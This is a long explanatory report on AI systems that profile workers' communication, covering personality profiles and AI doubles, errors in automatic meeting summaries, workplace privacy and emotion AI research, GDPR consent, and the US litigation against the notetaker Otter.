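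If a waiter is polite to guests and sarcastic with the cooks, a profile that averages the two would describe him as mildly sarcastic, which matches neither group's experience of him. Shang and colleagues, who cite Goffman, found that participants often defended the difference between how they naturally are and how they act at work. One said of their carefully structured messages, "It's about how I want to be presented." The researchers concluded that a profile should not aim for "a behavioral average."

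Averaging a worker's behaviour into a profile can lose much of the information about it. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites three decades of research showing that a person's behaviour varies more between situations than people differ from one another. In one study it describes, 72% to 74% of the variation in 26 traits among Reddit users was within individuals. That figure includes measurement noise, so the true share is probably lower.

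Suppose that Ana's bluntness is 4 out of 5 with her own team and 2 with clients, while Ben's is 3 with everyone. A profile that stores only the average gives both of them a 3, which is accurate for Ben but too low for Ana with her team and too high for her with clients.

A language model that acts out the profile might adjust for the fact that people are usually gentler with clients, but it would make the same adjustment for Ana and Ben because it has the same description of both. Harry and Feng split behaviour into the person's stable traits, the identity that a situation brings out in them (such as employee, parent or friend), and the situation itself. They prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation built on a fixed profile cannot reproduce the part of people's response to context that is specific to each of them, and using a longer profile or a larger model doesn't help.

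Harry and Feng's proof concerns simulated survey respondents rather than workers. A profile could also list how Ana behaves in each setting. Their solution is close to that, since it stores several identities for each person and selects one according to the situation. In their tests, it made behaviour depend more on context, as it should, but the part specific to each person was close to zero for every system, including theirs. Such a profile is possible in principle, but nobody has shown that it works.

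Even an accurate profile can harm someone by exposing what they chose not to show. One ASPECT participant preferred to come across at work as less worried and sentimental than the model's ratings suggested, but recognised that the ratings were accurate. Another had underrated their own tension until they read excerpts from difficult meetings and remembered feeling "really uneasy at the time". This was useful to learn in a private session, but it could have harmed them if their manager had read it first, since they had apparently got through those meetings without drawing attention to their unease.

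### What people did with their own profiles

In the ASPECT review sessions, participants thought aloud as they compared the model's facet scores with their own, and the researchers coded 411 of these judgements.

| Outcome | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The scores already agreed | 141 | 34% |
| The worker rejected the model's score | 142 | 35% |
| The worker chose a middle ground | 42 | 10% |
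| The worker adopted the model's score | 31 | 8% |
| Unclear | 55 | 13% |

Shang and colleagues call these counts approximate and estimate that five to ten judgements in each category could be borderline or wrong. The number of middle-ground outcomes is especially uncertain because they give it as 42 in one passage and 99 in another. Some of the agreement also came from ASPECT's default low scores.

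When a participant's own score differed from the profile's and the disagreement had a clear outcome, the participant kept their own score about two-thirds of the time, rejecting the profile's score on roughly seven facets per person. An employer who used the profiles without showing them to the people they described would have kept those rejected scores.

In 73 cases, people moved some or all of the way towards the model's assessment of them. Shang and colleagues mostly interpret these changes as corrections of self-bias. One participant had said they didn't often make people laugh, and was delighted to be proved wrong by examples of colleagues laughing. Another decided they had underestimated how much they talk. A third, who had rated themselves as unstructured, concluded that "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". The excerpts came from real conversations that the participants could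 remember, and people are often poor judges of themselves, so some of this must be genuine learning.

The evidence may also have persuaded people of things that were not true. ASPECT does not search for counterexamples, so participants saw evidence for only one side. They may also have been swayed by the screen marking large disagreements in red, by having a researcher on the call, and by their own comfort with AI. Several of the changes were flattering, and people need little evidence to believe that they are funnier and better organised than they thought.

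At least some participants noticed the problem. One lowered the talkativeness rating the model gave them from 5 to 4, because many of their replies were just "yes" or "done". They supplied these missing counterexamples from memory, and someone with a worse memory or less confidence might have accepted the 5.

Each reading is probably right about some of the 73 cases, but the study can't show how many because it had no comparison group. Shang and colleagues suggest that the original statistics understate how well the model did, since people later moved towards its scores. That follows only if people had good reasons to move. A fairer test would show some participants a deliberately wrong score, supported by real excerpts chosen to fit it. If participants adopted the wrong scores about as often as the model's actual ones, adoption would be weak evidence that the model was accurate.

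It would matter even more in an ordinary workplace, where the worker may read the profile with the manager who will decide their bonus. The worker could then seem self-aware for agreeing with the software and defensive for disagreeing, and defensiveness is one of the things it scores.

### Agents that speak as the worker

When a profile drives an AI agent, it is used both to describe a worker and to write new sentences under their name. Shang and colleagues tested this with ten invented workplace situations, such as giving a short progress update or answering a peer who questions the participant's approach, and filled in the names of each participant's team and tools. GPT then wrote three replies to each situation. One used only the situation, one added a description of the participant's style based on their self-ratings, and one used the ASPECT profile and some of its excerpts. Participants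 ranked the replies without knowing how each was produced, and rated how well each matched the way they communicate.

| Basis of the reply | Ranked first | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ASPECT profile and excerpts | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| Situation only (generic) | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Worker's self-report | 25.0% | 2.95 |

Replies based on the participant's profile did best, but only by a small margin. Their lead over generic replies was not statistically significant in the rankings and only just significant in the ratings. Participants preferred a reply that was not based on their profile in 115 of the 200 comparisons. Random ranking would have put each type of reply first a third of the time.

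Oddly, people's own descriptions of themselves produced the worst replies. People may not know how they write, or numbers without examples may lead a model to exaggerate, so that someone who rates themselves as fairly humorous gets a joke in every message. The model had real excerpts when it used the profile but none when it used the self-ratings, so the test can't separate the quality of the scores from the benefit of the examples. Adding the same excerpts to the self-ratings would have separated the two.

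Preferences also varied between participants in ways the averages don't show. Ten participants mostly preferred the replies based on their profile, four preferred generic ones, two preferred those based on self-report, and four had no clear preference. Participants tended to prefer generic replies for light coordination, such as a last-minute schedule change or planning a team celebration, where a neutral message is good enough and unlikely to offend.

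One of the four who preferred generic replies compared the experience to wearing a mask. Nobody minds that a cheap Halloween mask doesn't fit, but a mask "molded improperly to my face" is "deeply uncomfortable". A bland reply doesn't portray the sender, so it can't misrepresent them. When a reply uses the sender's favourite phrases and slightly too much enthusiasm, the sender can feel where the imitation is wrong. Improving a bad imitation might therefore make it feel worse at first.

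Shang and colleagues conclude that such agents should either be very accurate or clearly signal their limits. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a reason to doubt that accuracy is enough. Readers blame the software for a crude imitation's mistakes, but if an agent usually sounds just like someone, they will tend to blame that person when it is rude. A more accurate agent could therefore make fewer mistakes but damage the worker's reputation more with each one.

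The effect of a profile on how a worker is represented depends largely on who controls the model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish the target who is imitated, the creator who builds the model, the operator who uses it and the people who interact with it. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes a case in which one man is target, creator and operator. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications. He used it to draft text, then let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it. If the agent gives a foolish answer, Allaire can correct it, and employees will probably believe him.

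*Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) raises the prospect of job candidates sending an AI double to a first interview. Those candidates would have chosen to send it, but an employee whose company builds a "digital twin" of them from stored messages may have no such control. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a tutoring firm that uses a model of its most popular tutor while the tutor is ill, finds that customers are just as happy, and wonders whether it still needs the tutor. They also ask whether it is deceptive to secretly make a model more polite than the person it imitates. A firm might well want to do that, and people would then expect the employee to be as polite as the model.

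### Meeting summaries that misreport people

Most workers will never have a digital twin, but many already appear in automatic meeting records. These records can misrepresent someone by misreporting what they said, even without inferring anything about their personality.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when an AI assistant answers questions about a meeting. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, gave three OpenAI models the transcripts of 20 meetings. Another program generated natural questions, increasingly of the kinds that had led to faulty answers. GPT-5.2-chat's answers were unfaithful to the transcript or left out something important 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

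These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use because the program was searching for failures. In a separate comparison on five of the transcripts, the full search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a version that chose the kinds of question at random. A language model graded the answers, though its grades agreed fairly well with independent ratings. However, the assistants started from a finished transcript, so any transcription mistakes would add to the failures counted here.

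The most common failure, at 27% of the total, was overconfident paraphrase. For example, a model might turn an engineer's "I could maybe look at that next week" into a promise to fix the problem. In another 16% of failures, the model credited words to the wrong speaker. Better models did this less often, so GPT-5.2-chat probably did it in fewer than one in a hundred answers, even to questions designed to be difficult. Its distinctive failure was inventing tasks that someone had supposedly agreed to do. Most office meetings are more like informal design meetings than parliamentary sessions, in which people take turns to speak, and the design meetings caused about twice as many failures.

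An error rate of 1% or 2% is low for a single answer, but it matters more when people treat the answers as the official record, as Khairy and colleagues say organisations increasingly do. If an answer includes a promise the worker never made, someone who attended the meeting can object. But a manager who reads the record three months later to see who keeps their commitments will find only a promise that the worker apparently broke.

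Other mistakes concern people's identity. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) reports that four participants in a test of a system that wrote meeting recaps found the wrong pronoun next to their name. Some considered this minor, but others were uncomfortable. The mistake happened more often to people with non-Western names, and some of them felt excluded. Today's language models are much stronger than those of 2023, but they still can't work out someone's pronouns from a name they rarely encounter, and it would be better for them not to guess.

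A system can also fail to identify a person. In one test case in *OSynth* (2026), software gave the person responsible for a task a different invented name in each of two nearly consecutive meetings. Anyone who searched the records for that worker's contributions would have missed both. The software got the name right once it had a list of everyone in the workspace and a sample of the person's voice. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* warns that fixing one representational harm can make another worse. Similarly, to make sure a worker gets credit for what they said, the employer has to keep a voice sample that can identify them in every other meeting too.

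## What do workers lose when their communication is analysed?

People usually keep something private by not mentioning it, but software may infer it from their other messages. Suppose a worker moves three morning meetings in one month, asks a colleague to take her place on a business trip and stops joining the team for drinks on Fridays. Each message is harmless, and she sent each one to somebody who needed it. Software that analyses them together could infer that she is pregnant before she has told anyone at work. Similarly, if a worker asks people in other departments about their pay and then asks who is free on Thursday evening, the software could infer that the worker is organising a union.

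Such inferences will often be wrong. The first worker may have a bad back, and the second may be planning a quiz night. But even when an inference is wrong, a worker can lose some privacy, because they may have to reveal the truth to correct it.

A crude mood score can also expose private information that the software did not detect, because the worker may have to explain the score. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes a healthcare worker whose employer analysed staff's emotions from video and audio of their conversations with patients. The employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth. She had not told her employer she was pregnant, but felt "forced" to do so to explain the readings. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. This is a single case that a co-worker described to the researchers, so it doesn't show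 how often this happens.

### Information in the wrong place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what is wrong here without treating everything said at work as secret. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to phone the patient's employer.

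The theory describes any flow of information by five features. Suppose a worker writes to a colleague, "Sorry, slept badly again, you'll have the draft by four," and software uses the message to score the worker's mood.

| Feature | The message | The mood score |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is about | The worker | The worker |
| Who sends it | The worker | Software |
| Who receives it | One colleague | The worker's manager |
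| What it tells them | Why a draft is late | That the worker may be under strain |
| On what terms | As a courtesy between colleagues | Automatically, perhaps without the worker knowing |

Four of the five have changed. An employer's ownership of the system doesn't settle what people could reasonably expect when they used it, though most staff know that someone might read their messages during an investigation.

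Some of the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed drew the same distinction. A social worker did not mind staff surveys about how she felt, because she could choose what to answer, but she objected to software inferring her feelings from how she wrote. A teacher did not want software to report even that she was happy: "I don't know that anybody needs to know that either."

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) make two objections to contextual integrity. The first is that it covers plain facts, such as someone's age, but not what software can infer from other data. This seems fixable, because an inference is also information that somebody receives, as in the right-hand column of the table.

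The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a theory based on norms has trouble criticising a practice once it becomes normal. Recording is quickly becoming normal. According to Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, eight in ten firms now record meetings, four times as many as six years ago. Nissenbaum answers that a practice must also serve the purposes of the setting. Colleagues need to be able to admit mistakes and ask for help, so a practice that discourages this is bad for the workplace even after everyone has got used to it.

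Gajavalli and colleagues would rather define privacy as protection from the harms that come from using personal data. They surveyed 400 students about AI that infers personal data and uses it to pick job candidates or predict who will drop out of a course. The students expected the use of personality traits to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but they were much less inclined to call the traits themselves private. This definition fits workplace profiles well, because few people think of their extraversion as a secret but many would mind a manager using it to decide who gets a client. It fits the social worker's complaint less well, because she objected to being watched at all, however the results were used.

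### What workers report and what they fear

Most research on this subject asks people to imagine being profiled. The main evidence here about actual experience comes from six of the 15 US workers whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed for about 90 minutes each in 2021. These six knew that their employer used emotion AI, software that claims to infer feelings from faces, voices or text. The other nine imagined their employer adding it to whatever monitoring they already had. Some of the systems used cameras as well as speech, so not all of the harms come from analysing communication.

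The six workers described extra emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for producing or suppressing feelings because the job requires it. A customer service representative said the software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not perky enough. She is Black and had to stay upbeat even with racist customers. A teacher said she controlled her face and lowered her voice during online lessons to keep the software from revealing that she disagreed with a lesson plan. Her employer coached teachers on how they expressed themselves and warned that they might not be rehired. She came to feel that she could not even be angry, because one bad day would lead to an investigation.

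Customer service required friendliness long before AI, and interviewees generally accepted that an employer could care how they came across. They objected to software that tried to infer their feelings from their expressions. The software probably can't do that reliably, but the teacher still had to manage her facial expressions as long as her employer believed the readings.

The surveys are much larger, but their respondents describe harms they anticipate. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults who had just rated 28 scenarios.

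- 51% raised the loss of privacy.
- 33% feared unfair decisions about their jobs, such as being fired or denied a promotion.
- 32% saw no benefit to themselves.
- 31% thought it could help employers to notice health conditions and offer support.

One person hoped the software would notice a relapse of their obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did. A third of participants saw no benefit, even though the scenarios mostly described helpful uses. The researchers recruited extra people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness, so these percentages don't describe the US population.

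Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, analysed the comfort ratings from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In a nationally representative sample of 300, people were about six points more comfortable, on a 100-point scale, with software that inferred a group's mental health than an individual's. This supports the idea that aggregation matters to workers, though the difference is small. Trust seems to matter at least as much. Each extra point of trust in how an employer handles sensitive information was associated with about half a point more comfort, so a ten-point difference in trust corresponded to nearly as large a difference in comfort as switching from individuals to groups.

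People were also slightly more comfortable with the analysis of speech and text than of images and video. But in every scenario, the worker had consented and the employer would not share the data unless otherwise stated. People would presumably be less comfortable without those assurances.

A later survey of nearly 600 people in the US found low comfort with emotion AI in all 11 settings it covered, including the workplace, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025). In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) showed 33 people storyboards of software that senses wellbeing. The participants were people who govern workplace technology, build it or would supply the data. They worried about vague definitions of wellbeing, the limits of the sensors and the effects on relationships between colleagues. These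 harms were also anticipated rather than observed.

### What researchers have measured

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, cover electronic monitoring in general. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found that monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11), slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10) and practically no difference in performance (−0.01). Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people, and also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers' attitudes were more positive when monitoring was open and less invasive.

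These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of every 100 monitored workers were in the more stressed half, rather than 50. But an average over many kinds of monitoring can hide a large effect of one kind. Workers are probably less bothered by a log of when they enter the building than by software that scores every call. The result for performance should trouble employers more, because they often justify monitoring as a way to improve performance.

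Neither meta-analysis isolates the effect of profiling. To do that, researchers could record everyone in a workplace, tell a randomly chosen half that software will also infer their mood and personality, and compare stress and candour between the two halves. Any difference would come from the inference rather than the recording.

Even the effect of recording alone is uncertain. Two practitioner sources offer plausible opinions about it, not experimental results. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) predicts less spontaneity and more prepared statements, especially from people who worry that a recording will preserve their mistakes in a second language. The newsletter Confluence (2026) expresses confidence that recording makes people less willing to say controversial things, but calls the research on meeting transcription "emergent".

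*AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) reports more encouraging figures published by the notetaker company Read AI. In recorded meetings, non-managers spoke nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9% more than men. Recording might embolden quieter people or restrain those who interrupt them. But we can't tell without comparing these meetings with similar unrecorded ones, which a notetaker is not normally there to measure.

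### Performing for the software

Whatever effect monitoring has on average, some people clearly change their behaviour in response, and this makes the data worse. For example, when the teacher lowered her voice, the data her employer collected measured her self-control.

Suppose 20 people in a department of 100 are unhappy, and software classifies everyone correctly, reporting that 80% are in good spirits. Staff then learn about the scores, and half of the unhappy people start pretending to be cheerful. The figure rises to 90%, and management may credit its new wellbeing programme. The ten still classified as unhappy aren't necessarily the worst off, since they may be less able to pretend or too tired to try.

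Other people adapt their writing and speech to suit the software. Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). Some also shape what they say in meetings to influence the automatic summary, which Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) compares to gaming a search engine. One defence it discusses is to give repeated content less weight. But this would also penalise someone who repeats a point because nobody listened the first time.

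The simplest way for workers to adapt is to talk somewhere else. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone complained about the emotion monitoring, but only in person, so that the employer would not have a record. When frank conversations move offline, the software analyses only the blander messages that remain and may rate morale as fine. People who work from home can't talk to colleagues in person, so they either stay quiet or take a risk that their office colleagues can avoid.

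Workers who communicate differently because they are being analysed can also change for the better. If a manager stops shouting in a meeting because it is being recorded, other people benefit whatever the motive, although the manager may start shouting after the meeting instead.

### When the transcript finds another use

Workers can adapt only to the uses of their messages that they know about. Slack keeps data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit, according to Reworked. A joke from 2021 can therefore be used as evidence in 2026, when the people involved have forgotten the context and the software has no record of it.

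Sometimes workers' words are put to a new use within minutes. Stoller describes notetakers that stay on a call after some participants have left, record the others gossiping about them and email the transcript to the whole team. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (Clifford Chance, 2026) reports a US case in which a notetaker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after someone had left the meeting. Lawyers are nervous because transcripts preserve jokes and quickly corrected statements that nobody would put in the minutes, and the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand those transcripts, according to a New York Times report summarised in beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026).

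These records can help workers too. If the remarks in the US case were discriminatory, the person who had left was probably better off with a transcript. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) imagines proving that Janet, not John, had the idea that raised revenue by 20%. But the employer usually decides which records to keep and who can search them. Janet may need the company's permission to look for her proof, even though her manager can search for her mistakes at any time.

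Profiles make it easier to reuse records to discipline workers, because nobody has to read thousands of messages to find evidence. A manager interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues thought emotion AI could provide "concrete data" to "build a case" against someone the company already wanted to dismiss. Her example was hypothetical, but another interviewee had seen something close to it. Emotion tracking in a colleague's performance review suggested dissatisfaction, and management began to doubt whether the colleague could do the job.

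Contextual integrity does not easily account for cases like these. If a manager receives a transcript as minutes and later rereads it to prepare a disciplinary hearing, the sender, recipient, subject and content are the same. Roemmich and Andalibi propose adding purpose as a sixth feature, so that the rereading would count as a new flow. The original terms arguably covered purpose already, but few people state any terms when they join a meeting, so it is safer to ask about purpose explicitly.

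Model training is the hardest use to reverse. The best-known example is the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator published them during an investigation, and researchers turned them into a collection of about half a million messages from some 150 employees, most of them senior. The collection later became part of the Pile, a large set of texts for training language models. Staff who wrote to each other about lunch or a divorce could hardly have foreseen this. An employer that trains an agent on its own chat archive exposes the messages to far fewer people, but if someone later wants theirs removed, deleting them from the archive still does not remove what the model learned from them.

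### Complaints and organising

Before workers can complain together, they have to find out whether others earn the same, have the same trouble with a manager or would sign a letter. Most of those conversations happen before anyone is willing to be named. Profiling especially threatens these conversations because software can detect a pattern of contacts and topics before the group has decided to do anything.

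The Intercept reported in 2022 that Amazon was planning an internal chat app that would block words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". Amazon replied that it had not approved the programme and had no plans to screen many of those words. A language model could detect more than a word filter, because it could recognise a conversation about organising even if nobody used the listed words.

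None of the studies described here measured whether profiling leads to fewer complaints or weaker unions. The call-centre workers who complained only in person are evidence that some people become more careful, though they kept talking. Their boss sometimes overheard and stayed neutral, so the complaints did not go far. Organising by word of mouth is also harder among people in six cities who have never met than among people on one office floor.

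Employers also lose something, because bullying detectors only work if people keep writing candidly. If victims stop confiding in colleagues by chat because they know software reads it, the detector will have less to find, and a human investigator will later have less evidence.

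## Can workers freely consent to being profiled?

An employer could try to address these worries by asking workers for consent before software analyses their messages. A worker's agreement suggests that she accepts the loss of privacy, but it counts for little if she couldn't have refused or didn't know what she was agreeing to. It also doesn't cover anyone else in the conversation.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. They must also give it through a clear act, so a worker who merely leaves a default setting switched on has not consented.

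### The four conditions at work

Employees depend on their employer, which makes it hard for them to consent freely. In Opinion 2/2017, on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party concluded that employees are almost never able to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, took the same view in its Guidelines 05/2020 and advised employers not to rely on consent for most uses of staff data. Even without a threat, an employee whose contract is due for renewal may worry about how it would look to be the only person in the department who refused.

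Consent must also be specific to a purpose. Suppose a team agrees to have its meetings transcribed so that absent colleagues can catch up. If HR later wants to search the transcripts for people who might resign, the earlier agreement doesn't cover it, because the team never agreed to let software infer things about them from what they said.

Language models make it harder for employers to get specific consent. The older dictionary software counted words in fixed categories, which an employer could have listed on a consent form. A manager can use a language model to answer questions about the archive that nobody had thought of when staff signed. An employer could request consent to "any analysis that improves the workplace", but consent that broad is not specific.

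It is less clear how much a worker must know for consent to be informed. Nobody can foresee every conclusion that software will draw from three months of messages, just as a patient who agrees to a blood test can't foresee the result, but the patient does know what the laboratory is testing for. An employer could meet that standard by listing the traits and states it will infer, who will see the inferences and how often they are wrong. The ASPECT volunteers could have read all 92 questionnaire items in advance, and some of the results still surprised them. A worker who knows only that "AI may process communications" is in a much weaker position, because she can't tell whether the software will check her spelling or look for signs of depression.

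Profiling causes the most difficulty when a worker withdraws consent. She can stop further processing and usually have the data deleted, but withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. Her manager will still remember the score, and it may already have influenced a performance rating that the company keeps for other reasons. Deleting her messages also doesn't remove them from a model that has already trained on them. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) reports that the notetaker company Granola acknowledges this in its privacy policy. Withdrawing can also be revealing, since a manager may draw conclusions about the mood of a worker who opts out of mood analysis the week after a bad appraisal.

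### When refusal costs nothing

Employees regularly make bigger decisions than whether to be profiled, such as moving to another country for a job, so it would be patronising to say they can never consent. Some would also like to know how they come across in meetings.

The Board accepts that consent can be valid when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film in part of an office, and the employer asks everyone who sits there for permission. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. German law similarly allows consent at work when the employee gains some advantage or shares the employer's interest, though courts must still consider how dependent the employee is on the employer.

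A private coaching tool could pass this test. The worker would switch it on herself, only she would see the results, and her manager would not know whether she used it. The ASPECT study came fairly close, since volunteers processed their files on their own laptops and could check every rating.

The test is harder to pass when the employer sees the results, even if it never punishes a refusal. Suppose ten workers each have a different communication score from 1 to 10, and know their own. If nobody shares a score, their manager can only assume the average, 5.5, for each of them. Workers with a 6 or more gain by sharing. The manager then knows that the other five average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 share too. The remaining three average 2, so the worker with a 3 shares, and then the worker with a 2. Nine workers have now nominally volunteered their scores, and the manager can infer that the tenth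 has a 1.

When workers who expect good scores consent to profiling, employers may assume that those who refuse would score badly, which pushes more workers to consent. The legal scholar Scott Peppet called this the unravelling of privacy in 2011. The process would probably stop early in a real workplace, because workers rarely know their scores in advance and some object on principle. But a promise not to penalise anyone for refusing is still insufficient. As long as consenting can help someone get promoted, refusing puts workers at a disadvantage.

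### What employers rely on instead

Consent is one of several legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. An employer can also process data it needs to perform the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages, or data that another law requires it to process. To analyse communication, private employers mostly rely on legitimate interests. This basis does not require the worker's agreement, but the employer must show three things.

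- It has a lawful and genuine interest, such as stopping harassment or improving customer service.
- It needs the data for that purpose and could not reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way.
- The interests and rights of the people it analyses do not outweigh its own.

Most employers would probably struggle to show that they need the data they use for profiling. An employer that wants to know whether a department is overworked could look at its overtime or ask its staff. An inaccurate tool is also hard to justify as necessary. If a personality score puts 51 of every 100 workers in the correct half for job performance, as in the earlier calculation, an employer can't plausibly say that it needs the score to manage performance. Searching a worker's messages for threats after three colleagues have accused them of bullying would be much easier to defend than continuously searching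 everyone's.

Workers can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. This is weaker than a right to withdraw consent because the employer is the first to judge whether its own grounds are compelling. Data that reveal health or union membership need a further justification beyond legitimate interests. EU law bans most software that infers emotions from workers' voices or faces, even if workers consent or the employer has another legal basis.

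Some employers ask for consent anyway, perhaps to be safe, but this can lead to a fine. In 2019, the Greek data protection authority fined a PwC company €150,000 after it asked employees to consent to processing that it carried out on other legal grounds. The request gave staff the false impression that they had a choice.

### One person cannot agree for eight

A meeting of eight people produces data about all eight, but the host can consent only to the use of their own data. Message threads have the same problem, and they often describe people who aren't in them. If Ana tells a colleague that Ben has been impossible since his divorce, she can agree to an analysis of her writing style, but her message also contains information about Ben. Even in the ASPECT study, where everyone profiled had volunteered, the transcripts and group chats also contained their colleagues' words.

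It is hard to remove a worker who objects from the data, because other people's replies can reveal things about them. If Priya refuses and the software deletes everything she said, the transcript may still contain the reply "No, Priya, I don't think you're being paranoid."

A meeting profile based on consent therefore needs the consent of everyone in the meeting, and often at least one person probably won't freely give it. If each of eight people would freely agree with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

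| People in the meeting | Chance that all freely agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 20 | 12% |

If all eight people in a meeting agree to be profiled, that is little evidence of pressure, because colleagues tend to share opinions and a relaxed team might all be happy to take part. Unanimous agreement in meeting after meeting is more suspicious. Suppose a company asks for consent in 100 meetings of eight people, and everyone agrees in 98 of them. If people were deciding independently, each would have to refuse only about once in 400 requests. It is more likely that some of them didn't feel able to refuse. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes in *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* how participants go along with a recording that has already begun because objecting would disrupt the meeting.

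### US wiretap law

In the United States, people who never agreed to be recorded have sued the companies that make notetakers under laws originally written for telephones. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the contents of a communication unless one participant consents. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, or CIPA, requires the consent of all participants. Section 631 of CIPA covers tapping a communication in transit, and section 632 covers recording a confidential one.

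Federal law makes an exception for interception when one party consents, so a manager who switches on a notetaker can often supply all the consent it needs, whatever the others in the meeting think. But IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class action suits* explains that this exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invading someone's privacy.

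*Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, by the consultant O'Connell, puts damages at $5,000 per violation under CIPA and the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day under the federal law. If a court counted one CIPA violation for each of seven people who had not agreed, a single meeting could cost $35,000.

### The case against Otter

In February 2025, Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter, a notetaker with more than 25 million users. Brewer had no Otter account. That August he sued the company in federal court in California (*Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc*, 2025). According to his complaint, Otter asks only the host for permission, and only if the host isn't a customer, and even then it may not ask a host who has linked Otter to their meeting software. Emails warning participants before a meeting are off by default. Only the host can switch the notetaker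 off, whereas the complaint says that a rival, Read AI, lets any participant stop the recording.

In its privacy policy, Otter tells customers to make sure they have permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties" and says that it trains its AI on recordings and transcripts. Brewer says he knew nothing about the training. The notetaker did not show or link to the policy when it joined the meeting, so he had little chance of learning about the training there.

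Even account holders may not realise what they have agreed to. Barnes & Thornburg report that one click can give Otter access to a user's calendar, and that it then joins every meeting on the calendar, including those the user has declined. In September 2024, Otter emailed the engineer Alex Bilzerian a transcript of what investors had said after their video call with him, according to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026).

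The court combined Brewer's suit with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. The combined complaint also alleges that Otter creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, and it objects to how Otter discloses its data retention. As ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes the objection, users had to connect a clause saying that Otter keeps data for as long as its purposes require with another passage listing AI training as a purpose. Training has no obvious end date, so Otter could keep the data indefinitely.

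Otter replied that it acts on behalf of the account holder or host and is not a separate listener. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any injury or any private information they had disclosed.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). They were brought under the Wiretap Act, CIPA and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. O'Connell reports that the hacking claims failed because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss those laws require. Lee also found it plausible that Otter had a tortious purpose, which would make the account holder's consent irrelevant under federal law.

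The invasion of privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Clifford Chance notes that plaintiffs must give some detail of what a conversation was about, not just call it "private" or "sensitive". This requirement could deter workers from suing. Someone whose notetaker recorded a talk with HR about a miscarriage has a better claim than someone recorded in a budget meeting, but she would have to describe the talk in a court document to make it.

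Clifford Chance also overstates the ruling when it writes that the court held Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) more accurately states that the plaintiffs may proceed with their argument that Otter was an eavesdropper. Otter can still win by disproving the allegations, and no trial has tested either side's evidence.

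### A tool or a third party?

People can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, so it matters whether Otter is a participant's tool or a third party. A tape recorder that a participant puts on the table is a tool, while a stranger outside the door taking notes for his own use is a third party. A notetaker like Otter resembles the recorder because a participant switched it on, but it also resembles the stranger because another company receives the words and may profit from them.

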